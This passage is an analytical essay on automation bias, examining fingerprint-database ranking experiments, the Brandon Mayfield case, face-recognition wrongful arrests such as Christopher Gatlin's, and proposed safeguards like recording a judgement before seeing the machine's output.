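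One possible explanation is that people follow the aid to save effort. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation, about 80 per cent had not opened all the readings they needed to disprove it. Those who caught the error had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who didn't. But the rest of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all of the readings they needed. Saving effort is also a poor explanation for the errors with the tissue pictures, where all the evidence was on the screen and people without the AI made hardly any mistakes.

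Another is that advice is evidence, even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a person judges a tissue picture correctly with probability *h*, an adviser does so with probability *g*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the person is right are

odds = [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] ÷ [*g* ÷ (1 − *g*)]

Suppose someone who is right 96 per cent of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 6 to 1 that she is right, so she should keep her answer. If she thinks she is right only 75 per cent of the time, she will put the odds at 3 to 4, which favours switching. A warning that AI is fallible doesn't help someone who underrates herself. She may need to learn how accurate she is, and the experiments on warnings weren't designed to teach that.

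Citations can make a language model's advice look like stronger evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 71 to 83 per cent. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. But when wrong advice came with a supporting citation, they resisted it only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent without one. The doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source generously. Even so, a doctor could change her mind because of a citation while believing that AI is thoroughly biased, since she would be responding to apparent evidence.

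People may also anchor on the machine's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. Asking them to answer first should prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors answered either before or after seeing the machine's answer. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors can apparently answer first and still benefit. But Hayden and colleagues' students also ranked their diagnoses before they saw the chatbot's answer, and 26 of them still ended up less accurate. Anchoring can't explain this, because they had already answered.

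None of these experiments changed only the belief that technology rules out bias. To isolate that belief, researchers could give two groups of fingerprint examiners the same candidate lists and the same accurate figures for how often the top candidate is wrong. Only one group would get a lesson on how human choices about design and settings can bias a search. The researchers would then ask both groups whether a computer search can be biased, to check that the lesson had worked, and record how long they studied each print. If the group that got the lesson came to believe that the search could be biased but studied the prints no longer than the other group, the fallacy would be a poor explanation for the examiner who closes the file early.

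## Evidence from real casework, accidents and wrongful arrests

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far knew they were taking part in one. The main exception is a study that Dror and Wertheim reported in 2011 and published with colleagues in a journal in 2012. They put prepared candidate lists into the ordinary work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who thought they were handling real cases. In the main experiment, the position of the right print on the list changed how long examiners spent on it but had little effect on how often they missed it. Case reports are more alarming, because they describe people who were jailed after a computer search returned the wrong face or fingerprint. But they are much weaker evidence about how people usually treat a computer's answer.

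### Prepared lists in ordinary casework

The examiners were all experienced and qualified to testify in court. They worked remotely, through software that let the researchers add their own lists. The study used 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality, because earlier research had found that context influences examiners more when the image is poor. For each mark, a search of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints produced a list of 10 or 20 similar prints.

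The researchers then added the true match to some of the lists. They put it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received the same mark with the match in different places. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match, as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

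| Position of the true match | Lists | Wrongly excluded | Called inconclusive | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 14.1% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 304 | 16.1% | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 304 | 15.8% | 15.5% | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 15.1% | 11.2% | 26.3% |
| All | 1,832 | 14.9% | 12.5% | 27.4% |

The report doesn't give the number of lists for each position, but its percentages fit these counts, which add up to its total of 502 misses. Examiners excluded about 15 per cent of the matches, asserting that the prints came from different fingers, although the 27.4 per cent is sometimes taken for the share they excluded. The rest of the 27.4 per cent were inconclusive answers, some of which may have been sensible caution with marks this poor.

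The match's position in the ranking had no significant overall effect on how often examiners missed it. They missed it 2.4 percentage points less often when it was ranked first than when it was ranked lower, with a margin of error of about four points either way. At that estimate, ranking accounts for about 22 of the 502 misses, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to nearly three times that.

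Examiners did spend longer on the match when it was first on the list than when it was lower down. This was true even of last place, where the recorded time also included pressing extra buttons to submit the list. It was a reasonable way to divide their time, though it might look like complacency about the lower candidates. The first candidate was the true match on a quarter of all the lists, while the average candidate below it had less than a 2 per cent chance of being the match. The examiners didn't know these figures, but in ordinary casework too, most matches that a search finds are at the top of the list. They may also have needed extra time on the first comparison to get to know the mark.

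The true match's position in the list seemed to matter more when examiners were quick. If the recorded times are in seconds, the report's statistical model predicts that an examiner who spends 20 seconds on the true match will miss it 42 per cent of the time when it is at the top of the list and 55 per cent when it is lower down. At five minutes, the figures are 24 per cent at the top and 20 per cent lower down. Dror and Wertheim point out that this fits models of decision making in which biases influence hasty judgements more.

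But the researchers didn't control how long examiners spent on each candidate. Examiners usually took longer over the top candidate, so the matches they decided quickly in that position may have been unusually obvious. That alone could explain why they made fewer mistakes on them.

Another experiment in the same report, with new marks and about as many comparisons, doesn't support either finding about time. The position of the match had no significant effect on how long examiners spent on it (*p* = .30) or how often they missed it (*p* = .88), and the link between position and quick mistakes was reversed. This experiment is hard to interpret because it varied several things at once. The 2012 paper describes only the first experiment, so the evidence looks more consistent there than in the full report.

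The computer's scores mattered less than its ranking. In two experiments, the researchers spread some of the scores further apart, and this had no significant overall effect on misses in either. The conclusion in the report's abstract that the scores did not affect examiners at all is a little too strong, because in one experiment examiners spent longer on true matches with higher scores, and the scores seemed to matter in combination with other factors.

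### Did the top of the list cause false identifications?

There were only 49 false identifications in the 55,200 comparisons of the first experiment, and they clustered in the top two places. In 37 of these, the examiner had recorded more than one identification on the same list, which can't be right. Dror and Wertheim thought these were probably slips, such as a double click, but the other 12 also clustered at the top.

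In this experiment the researchers moved only the true match. The wrong candidates stayed in the order the search had given them, so those near the top probably looked more like the mark. Examiners who didn't know the ranking might have made the same mistakes, so the results don't establish that examiners trusted whatever the computer ranked first.

Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists that also contained the true match. They argue that if similarity were the cause, examiners would have made such mistakes only when the true match was missing. That doesn't follow, because an examiner judges each print separately. A close lookalike can convince her even if a better match comes later, and the closest lookalikes are near the top of the list.

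The reply also rests on very few cases. Examiners made four such mistakes on the 20-candidate lists, and each time the true match was lower on the list. But all four came from lists with more than one identification, so the examiner may have identified the right print as well. Without the probable slips, the only such mistakes were on 10-candidate lists, where the link with position was not significant (*p* = .10).

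Later summaries sometimes say that the researchers shuffled the whole list, which would have solved the problem. They shuffled some lists in the other two experiments, but not in the one that became the 2012 paper. The false identifications in the second experiment were again near the top of the list, but the published analysis combines shuffled and unshuffled lists. Analysing the shuffled lists separately would show whether examiners favour candidates in high positions regardless of similarity, although there were only 31 false identifications in total.

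The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that examiners in the 2012 study neglected the other candidates because they were confident in the system. The researchers didn't measure confidence, and a computer produced every list, so the study can't show whether examiners would have treated a colleague's ranking differently.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

The best-known fingerprint error involving a computer search followed the 2004 Madrid bombings. The FBI searched its database for a print from the investigation, and the computer returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, decided that one of them was a certain match. It belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, who spent 14 days in custody. The FBI withdrew the identification after examining the prints of another man, Ouhnane Daoud, and apologised to Mayfield, as the US Department of Justice's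 Office of the Inspector General recounted in 2011.

Mayfield's print was fourth on the computer's list, according to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006). So Green chose it over three prints that the computer had ranked as more similar.

He also had very little information that could have biased him against Mayfield. He told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that when he made the identification, he knew only an FBI number and that the print came from a left index finger. The candidate list showed no names. He learned whose print it was afterwards, when he looked for other copies of it.

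The Mayfield case is a better example of the danger of searching huge databases, which Dror and Mnookin warned about. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the official investigation by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, similarly called for particular care with candidates from the FBI's system. In a passage that Forensic Resources quotes, it cited "the elevated danger of encountering a close non-match", meaning a very similar print from the wrong person.

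After the error, the FBI Laboratory looked for others by reviewing earlier identifications from database searches with digital prints, and began checking the cases of prisoners awaiting execution whose convictions might rest on an FBI fingerprint identification, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Unlike a single case, a review like this can provide an error rate because it also counts correct identifications.

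### How Christopher Gatlin came to be arrested

Face recognition has led to more known errors of this kind. The Washington Post's account of Christopher Gatlin's arrest is detailed enough to show where the checks failed.

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. The guard suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Detective Matthew Shute watched the surveillance videos and visited homeless shelters without success. Months later, he put a still from a blurry video into a face recognition program that searched more than 250,000 police photographs. The man in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask. The program's manual called for a high-quality image, and the city's policy warned officers not to base any decision on a search result alone.

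The program returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin. In August 2021, officers showed the guard six photographs. He put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man. The officers didn't immediately accept this, and the guard then brought Gatlin's photograph back and said he was unsure. A second detective suggested that he imagine the two men in stocking caps. The guard picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

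Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail by the Post's count, or 17 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification after watching the video of it, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Gatlin sued, and ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) reports that his lawsuit now also names Amazon Web Services, whose software the police allegedly used. The company says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

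If the program's suggestion was wrong, this was a commission error, and steering a witness back towards the computer's candidate looks like automation bias. But detectives can become attached to a suspect from any source, including an anonymous tip, and the judge thought the detective had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not." He may have held that view all along, or only after the case had collapsed.

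The photo lineup was also a poor check on the program's match. The program had searched for people who resembled the attacker, so a witness might well pick its candidate even if he was innocent. The chance that such a lineup would reveal a mistake (*q* in the calculation of when checking is worthwhile) is therefore low, and prompting the witness makes it lower. Asking where the suspect was that day, or comparing his height and tattoos with the video, is much more likely to expose a wrong match.

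The harm from a wrongful arrest also falls mainly on someone other than the officer. If checking takes an officer a day and a mistake has few consequences for him, he may skip the check whatever he thinks of the software.

### What the known arrests can show

Published counts of wrongful arrests vary. The Washington Post knew of eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026, but the next month Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), named 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. By June the count had reached 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

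The lists also differ in whom they include. The Post counts Jason Vernau, whom the software correctly identified in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing his own cheque. The ACLU's list of 14 omits both Vernau and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a cheque that someone else had presented while he was elsewhere.

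Several of these people would have been easy to rule out. Yu and Wessler report that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, and that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In Nijeer Parks's case, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. So some officers gave a match far more weight than it deserved.

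None of this gives an error rate. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = arrests after a match × share that are wrongful × share of those that become public

Suppose, hypothetically, that American police had made 10,000 arrests using face recognition. The 14 known wrongful arrests would mean that 0.14 per cent were wrongful if every such case became public, but 14 per cent if only one in a hundred did. The real number of arrests is unknown, because few departments keep records and most states don't require police to disclose the searches. It must be fairly large, since New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

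The Post came closer to a systematic count by asking police departments for records. Of the 75 departments it found using the technology, 40 shared arrest records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to analyse. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence. This is good evidence that the practice is common among departments, but it doesn't show how often each department did it. Some of the people arrested were guilty. The Post's records included four arrests in Florence made without independent evidence, and one of the four people had pleaded guilty to theft.

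Lawsuits and news reports also leave out the officers who looked at a match, saw that it was wrong and closed the search, because nobody sues over that. Some of the arrests might have happened without the software, because police have always arrested people on weak identifications. According to the Post, 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness.

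It's even harder to tell what the people involved believed. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", which suggests great faith in the software's accuracy but doesn't show whether the writer thought it was impartial. The image examiner whose work contributed to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit chose him from hundreds of candidates. She was wrong, but she seems to have more than glanced at the images, because in a deposition she described the pattern of his facial hair and the fissure of his lips in detail.

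Kimberlee Williams's case allows a rough comparison between detectives who knew that software had identified a suspect and detectives who didn't. Someone on a mailing list for investigators had used face recognition to link her to bank fraud in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition software. Police in the other two heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first case. In all three counties, detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike and didn't check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland. The detectives who weren't told about the software were no more careful, but this is only one case, and the first county's suspicion gave the others an extra reason to believe the identification.

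The arrests are better evidence for Dror's original point about bias. The St. Louis program could suggest Gatlin only because police had arrested him before, on charges that included a burglary accusation prosecutors later dropped. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a search of police photographs will return innocent people from those groups more often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The software often isn't equally accurate, and the Post cites 2019 federal tests in which some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as White men. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black, although eight cases can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of whom police search for and whom they arrest.

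### Accidents and the stories people tell about them

Accident reports benefit from a full investigation, but people sometimes retell them to fit a theory. For example, some writers cite the crash of Continental flight 3407 in February 2009 as a case of over-reliance on automation. The aircraft stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and hit a house.

The official report is the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. It examined failures of monitoring, but also fatigue, training and professionalism. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's wrong response to the stick shaker, a device that shakes the controls to warn of a stall. It listed four contributing factors:

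- the crew didn't monitor the airspeed against a warning mark on the display;
- they broke the rule against unnecessary conversation at critical stages of flight;
- the captain didn't manage the flight effectively;
- the airline, Colgan Air, had inadequate procedures for choosing and managing airspeed on approaches in icy conditions.

None of them is over-reliance on automation. The failure to watch the airspeed comes closest, because pilots who leave the flying to an autopilot may stop watching the instruments. But the crew could also have missed the low airspeed because they were tired or talking. The crash was not an omission error either, because the automation flagged the problem. According to the NTSB, the display marked dangerously low speeds with a red and black bar. The stick shaker also correctly warned the captain, but he reacted badly to it.

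Other cases fit better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described testing the company's driver-assistance system. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote, because he was absorbed in emails and calls. This is a rare case in which the person explained his lapse in vigilance at the time. He stopped paying attention because the system had been driving well, which doesn't require any theory about human bias.

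Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office scandal as automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post office branches. Their accusers accepted its figures even though it was much more likely that the software was wrong. This may be the clearest large example of people treating a computer as infallible. But Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who blamed a "gross failure of management", and an organisation can defend software it doesn't trust in order to protect itself.

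### Hiding scores, shuffling lists and judging first

Researchers and police forces have proposed several ways to make an examiner's judgement more independent of the computer's output, such as hiding the scores it gives to candidate prints. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) reports that Dutch police examiners see each candidate's print, file number and score, but no names. The force is also considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, though the article says this needs more research.

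Hiding scores would probably change little in fingerprint work, if Dror and Wertheim's results are typical. The evidence on face comparison is mixed. Scores may have influenced people's ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, but Mueller and colleagues recommended showing them.

Shuffling has a clearer drawback. Suppose the true match is on a list of 20, comes first 80 per cent of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other place. An examiner who works down the ranked list will reach it after three comparisons on average, but she'll need between ten and eleven if the list is shuffled. That is a lot of extra work in a laboratory that lets her stop once she finds a match. If she has to compare every candidate anyway, she loses only the hint about where to look hardest.

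An examiner might also miss more matches without the ranking as a hint. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed roughly 28 per cent of matches on shuffled lists and 21 per cent on unshuffled ones, according to a calculation from the published model. The third experiment found no such difference. In both experiments, the shuffled lists misled examiners because they believed the order was real, which would not happen if they were told about the shuffling. Dror and Wertheim thought it "far from clear" that random ordering was warranted, because nobody had tested whether the ranking helps examiners more than it harms them.

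Reordering the candidate list or hiding the scores would not have helped Mayfield much. His print was similar enough that an examiner wrongly matched it even though it was ranked fourth, and it would have been just as similar at any other rank, with or without a score.

The most promising proposal is to have people record a judgement before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) describes an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. They did so in only a minority of cases. Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues thought this was because participants knew that the program was right only 68 per cent of the time, but the 2024 article suggests that judging first may also have been critical. Because every participant judged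 first, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In a database search, the computer has to find the candidates before the examiner can judge them, but she can still record what she sees in the crime-scene mark before she opens the list. The Dutch police already work this way, showing the examiner the candidate's print only after she has finished analysing the mark. An examiner who sees the clear print earlier may work backwards from it and start to see its features in the blurred mark. If she has already written down which ridges she can make out, a colleague can see what she added later.

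A detective could do the same by noting the suspect's apparent height, build and tattoos from the video before running a search. Some places have also restricted what police can do with a match. Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has put a similar protection into law, according to Yu and Wessler.

Written rules don't help if officers ignore them, as they did in St. Louis. Florence's policy also treated a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused to give the detective automatic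 immunity at this stage. An officer who might have to pay for a wrongful arrest has a stronger reason to check an alibi, whether or not he trusts the software.
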